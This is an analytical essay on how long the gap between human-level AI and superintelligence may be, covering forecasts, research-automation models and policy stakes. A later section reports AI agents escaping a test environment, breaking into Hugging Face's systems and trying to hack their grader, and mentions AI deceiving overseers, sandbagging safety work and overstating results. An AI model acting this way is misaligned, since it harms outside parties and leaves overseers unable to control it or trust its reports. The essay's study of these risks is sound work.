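Progress in mathematics would affect the length of the interval more if it carried over to AI research. Patel argues that it will, which is a major reason he expects superintelligence by 2030. Proving one more conjecture is worth little to a mathematician unless it helps people understand something, so working through long lists of problems, as AI does, leaves out much of the purpose of mathematics. AI laboratories, by contrast, want training methods that produce better models with less computation, and they are happy to use one without a theory of why it works.

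Patel also thinks that AI research, like the recent proofs, rewards enormous persistence and an ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. His example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Its main component, a technique called attention, was already known. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes someone could have put the pieces together two years earlier.

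That is a reasonable account of much of AI's progress, but the transformer is easier to find in hindsight. Researchers in 2015 could have combined the known techniques in a huge number of ways, and Douglas already knows which combination worked.

Checking ideas in AI research is also slower than in mathematics. A proof checker can verify an argument without training anything, but a new training method has to be tested by experiment. If a laboratory could run a hundred useful experiments a day and its AI researchers produced a million ideas, testing them all would take about 27 years. The AI therefore has to be good at choosing which ideas to test, which is a different skill from working through a list. The direct evidence is also mixed. In Epoch AI's October test, two models with a clear goal and plenty of experiments fell far short of a recent human invention.

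Still, Patel needs only part of the analogy to be right. Much AI research consists of making known programs run faster or improving training settings, and a computer can measure the results. If AI becomes superhuman at this work first, it could speed up research a good deal while people still choose its direction.

### Asking the question in the first place

In August 2026, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results, Ord argued in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that proof is only one part of mathematics. By Ord's account, machines have been taking over mathematicians' work for a century, starting with the parts that need the least judgement. Eminent mathematicians once spent about half their working lives on numerical calculation, which computers have completely automated. Over the last forty years, software has taken over most of the rearranging of formulas. AI is now automating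 proof, but someone still has to find questions worth asking and, occasionally, invent a new field.

Finding good questions is hard because there are so many bad ones. The mathematical statements that fit on one line of a journal outnumber the particles in the observable universe. A machine that went through them one by one, proving each true statement in a microsecond, wouldn't reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out. People somehow find interesting questions while looking at only a tiny fraction of the dull ones.

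Ord roughly estimates how much of the work lies in posing the question. If a theorem takes 200 bits of information to write down, the question of whether it is true takes 199, and the answer adds one. By this measure, Riemann supplied nearly everything in 1859, and Alpöge and Claude supplied a single bit. The calculation shows that a good question contains a lot of information, but it ignores how hard each bit is to get, and the last one took 167 years.

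His examples of new fields are more persuasive. Nothing stopped the ancient Greeks from inventing probability theory. Euclid could have learned the main ideas of curved, fractal and higher-dimensional geometry in an afternoon from drawings in the sand, yet nobody thought of them for two thousand years. If new fields required only technical power, these should have come much earlier. A machine could therefore be far better than people at proof without having the ability that produces new fields.

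Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask deep questions or discover new fields, so lacking those abilities may not hold it back much. This argument works well for problems people have already stated, but not for ASI in the strict sense, which must also match or beat people at finding problems. Ord says there is very little evidence either way on whether AI can do this, and he allows that it may learn to do so very quickly.

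The Riemann proof might eventually provide some evidence. In March, Tao said that mathematicians prize the problem because they expect a proof to need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Sanderson thinks the two would have very different implications for AI. He would expect a model that knows every field to spot connections like the one found when the number theorist Hugh Montgomery showed the physicist Freeman Dyson a formula about the zeros in Riemann's problem, and Dyson recognised it from work on atomic nuclei. Building a new theory would take so much more intelligence that Sanderson would be surprised if that intelligence didn't show up in other work too.

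Alpöge describes bringing two ideas together, which sounds more like a connection, but nobody can be sure until people understand the proof. His attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

Training a model to invent good concepts would be hard because it can take so long to find out which ones are good. Group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, grew out of a question about solving equations. Joseph-Louis Lagrange noticed that symmetry mattered to the question but didn't answer it. About fifty years later, Niels Abel proved that no general formula exists for equations of the fifth degree, and Évariste Galois began to work out the theory behind this. Other mathematicians rejected his papers. By Sanderson's account, mathematicians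 took about a century to agree that the idea was valuable. A training method that rewarded whatever experts approved of at the time would have discouraged work like Galois's.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see this divide far beyond mathematics, describing a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. If they are right, fast progress on proofs is weak evidence of progress in business strategy or political judgement. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. But the gap could be growing even if AI is also improving at open-ended work, only more slowly and with fewer good tests to show it.

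### From single skills to general ability

Every skill in the table has a clear score, which is partly why researchers could date when AI crossed the human range. The record therefore consists almost entirely of skills whose results can be verified, and omits skills like giving wise advice, for which there is no standard rating.

The record also leaves out crossings that haven't finished. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* began from a request by AI Impacts to study intellectual skills "where machines have surpassed humans". Suppose AI reaches beginner level at ten skills in 2000, then takes ten years to pass the best people at five of them and sixty years at the other five. Someone who collects finished crossings in 2026 will find only the five that took ten years, though the average for all ten is 35 years. The project also looked at skilled manual work, where machines were still mostly worse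 than people, and such skills can't yet add long crossings to the average.

Selection can also bias the known examples toward slow transitions. If one new model takes a minor office skill from poor to superhuman, probably nobody writes a case study about it. People know about draughts and chess because programmers worked on them from the 1950s, when computers were extremely weak, so the best-known examples may be among the slowest.

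Because investment in AI is growing, the historical figures are too long for today. As a rough illustration, suppose the computing power available to chess programs doubled every two years. Over the 49-year crossing, it would have grown about 24 million times, or by 7.4 factors of ten. Effective compute now grows tenfold each year, so AI would cover the same distance in 7.4 years. The 22 years from slightly above average to the top correspond to 3.3 factors of ten, or a little over three years at the current rate. These figures leave out improvements in chess algorithms, and including them would make the distances longer. But 3.3 factors of ten lies between the two estimates for human professions given earlier, 1.6 and almost four, which is some reason to take a figure of that size seriously.

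The time also depends on how much effort developers put in, not only on hardware. StarCraft took twenty years, but only two of those came after DeepMind announced its project in November 2016. Before that, most of the people writing StarCraft programs had far fewer resources. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computation for the Navier–Stokes problem in under four days. By the time a general AI reaches human level, its developers will probably be spending enormous sums on whatever it still does badly, so the last skills may get more effort than chess ever did. But that effort can't keep growing at the same rate forever, and money helps less with skills where nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one.

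For a verifiable skill that laboratories care about, one to four years seems a fair guess for how long AI takes to go from matching ordinary human performance to passing the best under present conditions. The same guess shouldn't be used for general ability, because under a strict definition of ASI the interval depends on the slowest skills, which are likely to be open-ended. The most useful new case study would examine a skill such as choosing research questions, and would date when AI matched an ordinary scientist and when it passed the best. By late 2026 there was no good evidence for either date.

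## Forecasts of the time between AGI and ASI

Published forecasts of the time between AGI and ASI range from a few months to about thirty years. The longer forecasts are mostly older. Forecasters also use different start and end points for the interval, so they disagree less than this range implies.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked respondents to assume that AI could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and to estimate the chance that it would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%. A constant chance of 4.5% a year fits both answers closely, and would put the median interval at about 15 years.

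AI Impacts asked a similar question in 2016 but defined the start and end of the interval differently. The interval started when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and ended when AI was "vastly better than humans at all professions". The median respondent gave a 10% chance that it would last at most two years and a 50% chance that it would last at most thirty. In the 2022 survey, the median chance for thirty years was 60%.

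AI Impacts' question also counted AI as vastly better if it was vastly cheaper. If prices fall by a factor of four to ten each year, a machine that now costs as much as a human worker will cost between a sixteenth and a hundredth as much in two years. That arguably meets the definition without any gain in ability, so 10% looks too low for the question as worded. Respondents were probably thinking about ability, or hadn't considered prices.

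Other evidence also suggests that respondents hadn't thought the questions through. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) points out that in a 2023 survey, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, but 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, yet the change of wording moved the median by 69 years. An interval of 15 or 30 years from the same kind of survey is therefore weak evidence, even of what AI researchers believe.

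Newer panels have mostly forecast when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the eighth round of a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). The topics it lists include dates for AGI, what could enable or block it, and AI's effect on society by 2040, but not how long ASI would take to follow AGI.

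### Thirty-three months on Metaculus

On the forecasting website Metaculus, casens (2021) asked in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* how long superintelligence would take to follow. By October 2025, 332 people had answered. Their median was about 33 months, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 9 to 135 months. In November 2024, the median had been 42 months, with a middle half from 12 to 142, and forecasters gave about an 11% chance that the interval would exceed fifty years.

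The fall from 42 months to 33 is small compared with that spread. Over roughly the same period, the median forecast rose on a related question, Barnett's *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, about a superintelligent "oracle" that answers questions. It was 19.7 months in December 2024 and 22.4 months in October 2025, when the question had 240 forecasters. Together, the two changes give little reason to think that opinion on Metaculus shifted towards a shorter interval.

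The 33 months start at "weak" AGI, which is an easy standard to meet. A system has to pass a version of the Turing test, in which it must converse like a person, and three much narrower tests. It could pass all four and still be unable to learn a new job. The 33 months therefore include some of the time between weak AGI and an AGI that matches people at most things.

Metaculus also has a stricter question about the first "general AI system", and its forecast conflicts with the 33-month interval. In October 2025 the median date for weak AGI was October 2027. Adding 33 months puts superintelligence in mid-2030, but Metaculus (2020) had a median of June 2033 for the first general AI system, three years later, even though a superintelligence ought to pass any test of general intelligence that people can pass. Some of the gap may arise because medians from separate questions don't add up exactly,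 the questions had different forecasters, and the stricter one requires a robot to assemble a model car, which could push its date back. Still, the gap is about as long as the interval itself. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the Metaculus AGI forecast still had a median of 2033 in February 2026.

Metaculus forecasters normally improve by seeing how their questions turn out, but nobody has seen an interval between AGI and ASI. The forecast is probably best read as a summary of what interested people believed in 2025. Most of them had no detailed model of what happens after AGI.

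### From Automated Coder to ASI

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, does have a detailed model. It has largely dropped the term "AGI" in favour of narrower milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace all the human programmers at a leading AI company |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Replace all its human researchers as well |
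| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the company's best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Match the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| ASI | Exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between the best and the median professional |

When the group uses "AGI" in its charts, as in Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it means Top-Expert-Dominating AI. That is close to the threshold for superintelligence on Google DeepMind's 2023 scale. The group's milestones don't include an AI at the level of a median person. Such an AI would probably come before Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and could come before or after the Automated Coder.

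Suppose the best human at a job is one in a million, or about 4.75 standard deviations above the median. Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to reach that level, and the last step, to ASI, is another 9.5 standard deviations. If a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth 1.2 standard deviations, as Redwood Research estimated for skills within a profession, the last step takes about eight tenfold increases, or eight years at the current rate of growth. The narrower estimate of the human range, at three standard deviations per tenfold increase, gives a little over three years. Nobody knows whether either rate holds so far above the best humans, but for AI to reach ASI by this definition within months, it would have to speed up its own development enormously.

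### How the model gets from milestones to years

In the model, AI first learns to write all of a laboratory's code, which lets the laboratory run experiments faster. The laboratory then runs short of computing power for experiments, so further gains in coding ability help less and less. From then on, progress depends on "research taste", or how good the AI is at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Better taste lets the laboratory learn more from each experiment, and it uses what it learns to build AI with even better taste.

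This loop accelerates only if AI's taste improves faster than good ideas get harder to find. In the median case with Eli Lifland's settings from December 2025, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. But in 38% of the simulations, each doubling was quicker than the one before, and in 17%, each took no more than about 70% as long.

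If the first doubling takes three months, five doublings take 22 months when each takes 20% longer than the one before, and about eight months when each takes 70% as long as the one before. The simulations also include new chips, so a laboratory can still reach ASI if the loop fizzles out, but it has to wait for those chips.

With those settings, the model gave a 26% chance that ASI would follow an Automated Coder within a year, and 43% within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly for two reasons. The model leaves out AI that designs and manufactures chips or speeds up the whole economy, and laboratories with vast amounts of AI labour could choose research that needs fewer experiments. Lifland's median was then about two years, while that of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, was about a year and a half. Kokotajlo called the model the best of its kind, but trusted its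 takeoff forecasts less than its forecast of when the first milestone would arrive.

The model bases its figure for how quickly research taste improves on past data about how fast AI has crossed the human range on various measures. Those data are biased towards skills with clear scores, which research taste lacks, so the model has the same bias.

The group's forecast dates shifted considerably during 2026. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI about a year and a half earlier, so the time between the two milestones hardly changed. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) gives medians for the Automated Coder of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

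The August version also added the time it takes to train a model with each new improvement, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes two further adjustments that Halstead made by hand. To allow for AI that speeds up chip production, Halstead capped the time from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI at two, five or ten years in most simulations. To allow for delays that nobody has thought of, as retraining was until the group noticed it, Halstead gave each simulation a 25% chance of taking at least six months. Both adjustments are sensible guesses, but they make both ends of the range depend on judgement.

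### What changed in November 2026

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher, and he gave only a 50% chance of one before 2029.

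Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which had less than a 4% chance of happening by November even under Kokotajlo's settings from August. They then discarded every simulation that didn't match the new estimate. In the rest, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler methods gave later dates. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending the trend in Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028.

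These forecasts imply a very short gap between the two milestones. Suppose someone gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 65% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 50% chance. Then the second arrives by that date in about three-quarters of the cases where the first does, no more than a year later and often within months.

Part of this result comes from how the group built the model. Settings that make AI a big help to researchers before full automation also tend to make it a big help afterwards, and the group deliberately linked how quickly AI improves at coding to how quickly it improves at research taste. As a result, most simulations with a large early speed-up also have a fast takeoff. In December 2025, Kokotajlo was unsure whether early arrival and fast takeoff went together. If AI took over the research later, far more chips would be available by then, which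 could make takeoff faster.

The model is also sensitive to choices that can't be settled with the data. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing one setting, which controls how quickly longer software tasks get easier for AI, could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The group behind the model had reduced its reliance on that setting by August, when it began to forecast mainly from how much AI speeds up programmers. METR's own model has fewer parts, but it doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, so it can't be used to estimate how long ASI would take after full automation.

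### From AI research to everything else

Even if AI replaces every AI researcher in 2027, that wouldn't show that it is about to match the best lawyers and surgeons. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people who expect a long wait have usually doubted the step from automating AI research to matching experts in other fields. They think AI will need data from those fields, which takes time to collect however good the AI is at research. METR's estimate is not evidence against their view, because METR studied how fast one laboratory was improving its models.

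That seems right as a criticism of how the group used the evidence. The group models the step to Top-Expert-Dominating AI as more of the same research, and describes its own conversion from research skill to general ability as very rough. Tadepalli thinks a bottleneck in tasks without clear answers is plausible, but doesn't claim to have shown that one exists.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI had sped up Anthropic's researchers as much as the forecast requires. In such models, making each researcher *n* times as fast has about the same effect as employing *n*² times as many. A sevenfold speed-up is therefore equivalent to 49 times the staff, and a laboratory would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep using the newest models instead of GPT-5.2.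 If the remaining 60% can do the same work with the newest models, the effect is the same as having 1.67 times the staff, so the speed-up over GPT-5.2 is the square root of 1.67, or about 1.3.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-5.2 was already useful, so the 1.3 leaves out whatever earlier models had contributed. The 1.3 also comes from a different company. But people probably find it easier to say how many colleagues they would trade than how many times faster they have become, and the baseline alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 1.3 and seven. If the true speed-up was closer to 1.3, AI was contributing much less to progress than Lifland and colleagues inferred, and dates in 2027 become much less likely.

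### Patel, Christiano and Erdil

Several other people published forecasts that month. Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months. Paul Christiano, who in 2018 had made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff, gave new odds in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thought some people were overreacting to METR's report, but agreed with the general direction.

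| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | AI can replace all AI researchers | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano | AI is much better than people at almost everything | About one in three within a year |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
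| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Patel | AI is at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Some of these limit the interval, though none is a forecast of it. Patel says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models lack basic abilities to learn, and that it is "totally wrong" to think GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. If no AGI in the strict sense existed in November 2026 and Christiano's one-in-three case comes true, AGI and ASI will both arrive within the same twelve months. Someone who thinks that AGI arrived with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 would count an interval of up to two years for the same events.

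Erdil's median of 2040 is for the full automation of work, so it can't be compared directly with Kokotajlo's expectation of superintelligence in 2027. Full automation may need robots, factories and permission as well as intelligence. For the same event by the same date, Erdil gives a probability of 20% and Kokotajlo gives one of over 50%. Patel reports that neither considered this a huge difference, and that both thought society needed a serious plan.

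### What they disagree about

Some of the disagreement is only about words. Lifland and colleagues use "AGI" for an AI that matches the top experts at virtually everything, while Tadepalli describes their forecast of such an AI as a prediction of "superintelligence". Headlines about AGI by 2028 and superintelligence by 2028 could therefore refer to the same forecast. The event Christiano forecasts sounds more demanding, since it requires AI to be much better than people rather than as good as the best of them.

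Forecasters also make different assumptions about what governments and companies will do. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically possible. Christiano's one-in-three estimate likewise assumes that nobody slows down. Metaculus users have to allow for wars, regulation and an agreed pause. The same person could consistently expect an interval of one year if nobody slows down and three years in practice.

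Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about the feedback loop, mostly about *r* and the supply of experiments. Erdil gives a 10 to 20% chance of a software intelligence explosion in the next three years. He imagines this as perhaps ten years of progress in six months on a fixed supply of chips, and thinks there is too little evidence for a higher figure. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. METR's report did little to settle the disagreement because Anthropic's supply of chips was not fixed.

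Forecasters who agree about the loop can still disagree about whether AI research can overcome obstacles in other fields. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as the need for enormous amounts of data to "melt away" once research speeds up. Someone could accept that software will improve a thousandfold in a year and still doubt that such weaknesses will disappear for skills where feedback comes from patients, courts or customers. On that view, AI would be superhuman at research and mathematics in 2027, but AGI in the strict sense and ASI would arrive together years later.

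That would delay ASI without necessarily lengthening the interval between AGI and ASI. If the same missing data holds back both, both might arrive soon after AI gets that data. Erdil could be right about 2040, and ASI could still follow AGI by less than a year. A forecast of late ASI is therefore weak evidence that the human-level stage will be long.

### Evidence the forecasts share

Much of the apparent agreement among experts in the November forecasts comes from one source, METR's report. It was the largest single reason Lifland and colleagues changed their minds, and Patel cites it as evidence that AI is already speeding up research. Mowshowitz presents the new forecasts from Christiano and the AI Futures Project as reactions to it. If METR's estimate is too high, most of these forecasts are too early.

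The forecasters also influence each other. In his August estimate of how quickly AI's help to programmers was growing, Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, helped Patel research his essay. One of the methods in the November update was a simple model by Tom Davidson, which gave superintelligence in about a year if improvements in software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. Forecasters have also tended to move together. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* (2026), in 2025 people moved their dates for AGI later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again. Five forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

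Forecasters may still agree because the evidence is good, and those who expected fast progress have a better recent record than those who didn't. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Nearly everyone had underestimated it, superforecasters and the public most of all, and AI experts less so. Those who overestimated it were mostly the heads of AI companies, and they were only slightly too optimistic. Events they predicted within six months tended to take six to eighteen.

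This is a good reason to take early dates for AGI seriously, but a weaker reason to accept a short interval, because everything Todd scored happened before AGI, while people were still doing much of the research. The AI Futures Project's own forecasts show that even progress before AGI is hard to predict. Its December 2025 model put fully automated coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, mostly because the group had changed how it modelled AI's help with research. Less than a year later, the group moved its forecasts sharply earlier in response to one report on that subject.

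If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, it will provide the first direct evidence on the last step. Lifland and colleagues' forecast implies that AI would then match experts in nearly every other field within about a year. If, after two years, AI were still clearly worse than people at running a business or learning a new job, Tadepalli's doubts would look justified, however fast AI research had become. Erdil's predictions for 2027 are easier to check. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

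## Why the length of the interval matters

If human-level AI came ten years before superintelligence, people would have time to make and correct mistakes, pass laws and change jobs, almost none of which they could do in ten weeks. But a long interval has its own dangers, and proposals to lengthen it are controversial even among people who expect superintelligence soon.

### Failures that people can still recover from

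In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes how they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei thinks that a more capable group with the same goals could have caused a catastrophe. He worried in September that within 6 to 12 months, such a group might take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

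While AI is only about as capable as people, most failures should do limited damage. Investigators can find out what went wrong, and developers can change how they train and test the next model. If each round of investigation and changes takes six months, a three-year interval allows six rounds and a three-month one allows none.

People have to notice a failure before they can learn from it. Rob Reich, a political scientist on a panel described in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, worried less about how AI agents had coordinated than about what looked like deliberate deception. If an AI hides its failures well, people could learn little from even a long human-level stage.

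The lesson also has to apply to more capable systems. Amodei thinks it made little sense to slow AI down in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment (whether they pursued the goals their developers intended) would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers the models of 2026 far more informative. But the same problem could recur if ASI differs from human-level AI as much as today's agents differ from the chatbots of 2023. People would then learn some lessons only from ASI itself.

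### Safety research done by human-level AI

AI companies hope that AI will help them work out how to make ASI safe. How much safety research gets done before ASI depends on the length of the interval, and also on whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research, which makes AI more able. Suppose people working alone would need six years to get from AGI to ASI:

| Capability research | Safety research | Pause in capability research | Interval | Safety progress, in years at the human pace |
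|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pace | Human pace | None | 6 years | 6 |
| 5 times faster | 5 times faster | None | 1.2 years | 6 |
| 5 times faster | 2 times faster | None | 1.2 years | 2.4 |
| 5 times faster | 2 times faster | 1 year | 2.2 years | 4.4 |

If AI speeds up capability and safety research equally, a short interval does not reduce the amount of safety research done. The case in the third row is more worrying, and there is some reason to expect it. Developers can score the models that capability research produces on tests, but no test can reliably show how a model will behave once it is much more capable than the people testing it. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that AI is improving much faster at verifiable tasks than at open-ended ones, AI may help safety research less than capability research.

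Amodei believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. He doubts that people are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, and calls the companies' plans to use AI to speed up safety research "nebulous".

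In the last row, a year's pause adds two years of safety progress, but a year's pause before AI could help with safety research would add only one. This is a reason to pause at human level rather than earlier, if people can trust the AI's research. An AI with bad goals might do poor safety work on purpose, and even a well-meaning one might overstate its results, as models did when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method.

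### Laws, institutions and jobs

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the wise but slow tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. The American response to the incidents of summer 2026 gives some idea of how fast these institutions actually move. On 16 September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations cited the incidents in a letter asking the Senate for binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). On 19 November, three members of the House of Representatives released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. One of them, Sara Jacobs, complained that companies write their own rules while their models "hack other companies' systems" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

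A draft of the bill followed in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) point out in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to take effect. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, ten months after the end of the period that worried Amodei.

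States can sometimes act sooner. California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). After a law passes, a regulator still has to hire people who can test models, then find out which rules fail and get them changed, which could easily take several years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing the pace of change can buy valuable time, but they want societies to use it to reform institutions and become more resilient rather than keep everything as it is.

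Workers also need time to change jobs. Suppose AI eliminates 20 million jobs, and an economy can move four million people a year into other work. If the losses are spread over ten years, two million people a year lose their jobs and nearly all of them soon find new ones. If the losses are spread over two years, 12 million people are still out of work at the end, and finding jobs for them all takes another three years.

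In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect workers to adapt by moving to tasks that AI has not yet automated. Many such tasks would remain if AGI meant reaching human level at six skills out of ten, but under the strict definition AI can do every cognitive task. Workers would then depend on physical jobs, or on cognitive jobs protected by high AI prices, laws or customers who prefer people. Time before strict AGI may therefore help workers more than time after it, though slow adoption could give them extra years to adapt even if ASI arrives quickly.

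### What a six-month lead is worth

Governments also care about the interval because one country or company might get through it before its rivals. In *Not all short timelines are created equal* (Planned Obsolescence), Ajeya Cotra proposes a way to measure what such a lead would be worth. Her baseline is the average rate of progress over the last twenty years in physical technologies such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. She then supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields, and asks how many years of baseline progress the fields would make in each calendar year.

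Many sceptics would answer one, or slightly more. People who expect what Cotra calls a slow takeoff think AI can greatly speed up its own development only after it has automated the physical work too, including making chips. They still expect an unrecognisable world within years. On the fast view, AI improves its own software for months while physical technology hardly changes. Then, within months, weeks or even days, it produces inventions that would have taken people centuries, and anyone outside the AI companies would get very little warning.

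Multiplying the rate by the length of a lead gives the lead in technology. For a country six months ahead, with rates chosen only as examples:

| Years of progress per calendar year | Technological lead |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9 months |
| 10 | 5 years |
| 400 | 200 years |

Armies already use a lot of equipment that is decades old, so a nine-month lead in weapons would hardly matter. A 200-year lead would be like a modern army facing one from the 1820s. Cotra thinks a country whose weapons were centuries ahead would probably have a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to impose its will on everyone else.

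If one country reaches human-level AI six months before its rival and the interval lasts five years, both countries will have human-level AI for four and a half years before either has superhuman AI. They could use that time to negotiate, or to copy or steal each other's methods. If the interval lasts three months, the leader will have superhuman AI three months before its rival has even human-level AI.

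Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a decisive advantage. Hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly in private companies, so they think countries can't keep the important knowledge secret. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. They expect the benefits to come over decades and go to whichever country uses AI best, so a head start of a few months would make little difference.

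This is a good argument if progress in physical technology stays near its old pace. But it doesn't refute the fast view, since a country that used only a tenth of a 200-year lead would still be 20 years ahead. AI Snake Oil also leaves military AI, where a short lead could matter most, for later essays. However, new weapons need testing and factories, so the fast view's rates in the hundreds are hard to believe unless ASI can also speed up experiments and construction enormously.

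Cotra's measure also applies to peaceful change. She would welcome a slowdown if it gave people a year or two to absorb 2100's technology before they had to deal with 2200's.

### What could go wrong in a long interval

During a long interval, dangerous abilities get cheaper while nobody has ASI to help defend against them. Claude's attack on the HAWK signature scheme cost about $100,000 to find. If the price of AI falls fourfold a year, the same work would cost $25,000 after one year and about $100 after five. Genewein and colleagues imagine a world in which virtually anyone could spend a few dollars on an AI run like the one that found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux.

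Defenders would have the same tools, and that run also produced draft fixes for the flaws. But defenders have to install each fix on every computer, because an attacker needs to find only one without it. Biological weapons could be worse, because people can't update their bodies the way they update software. Faster progress to ASI might therefore shorten a dangerous period, if ASI turned out to be safe and its owners used it for defence. Those are big assumptions, and the same ASI could also help attackers.

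A long human-level stage might also entrench whoever is in power. Governments depend on officials, police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. A ruler with millions of obedient AI workers would need fewer of these people, and after ten years might be very hard to remove. Slowing AI development could likewise protect the leading companies. Amodei acknowledges that his company, Anthropic, which is one of them, has been accused of regulatory capture (shaping the rules to suit itself) for supporting regulation. A short interval could also concentrate power, and much faster, so the risk of entrenchment is a better reason to limit what anyone may do with AI than to hurry.

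If ASI would cure diseases, a longer interval also means that more people die before the cures arrive. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. The number of additional deaths depends on what AGI can do by itself, and on how much of the delay in curing diseases comes from clinical trials rather than a shortage of ideas.

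### Waiting periods and limits on growth

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability.

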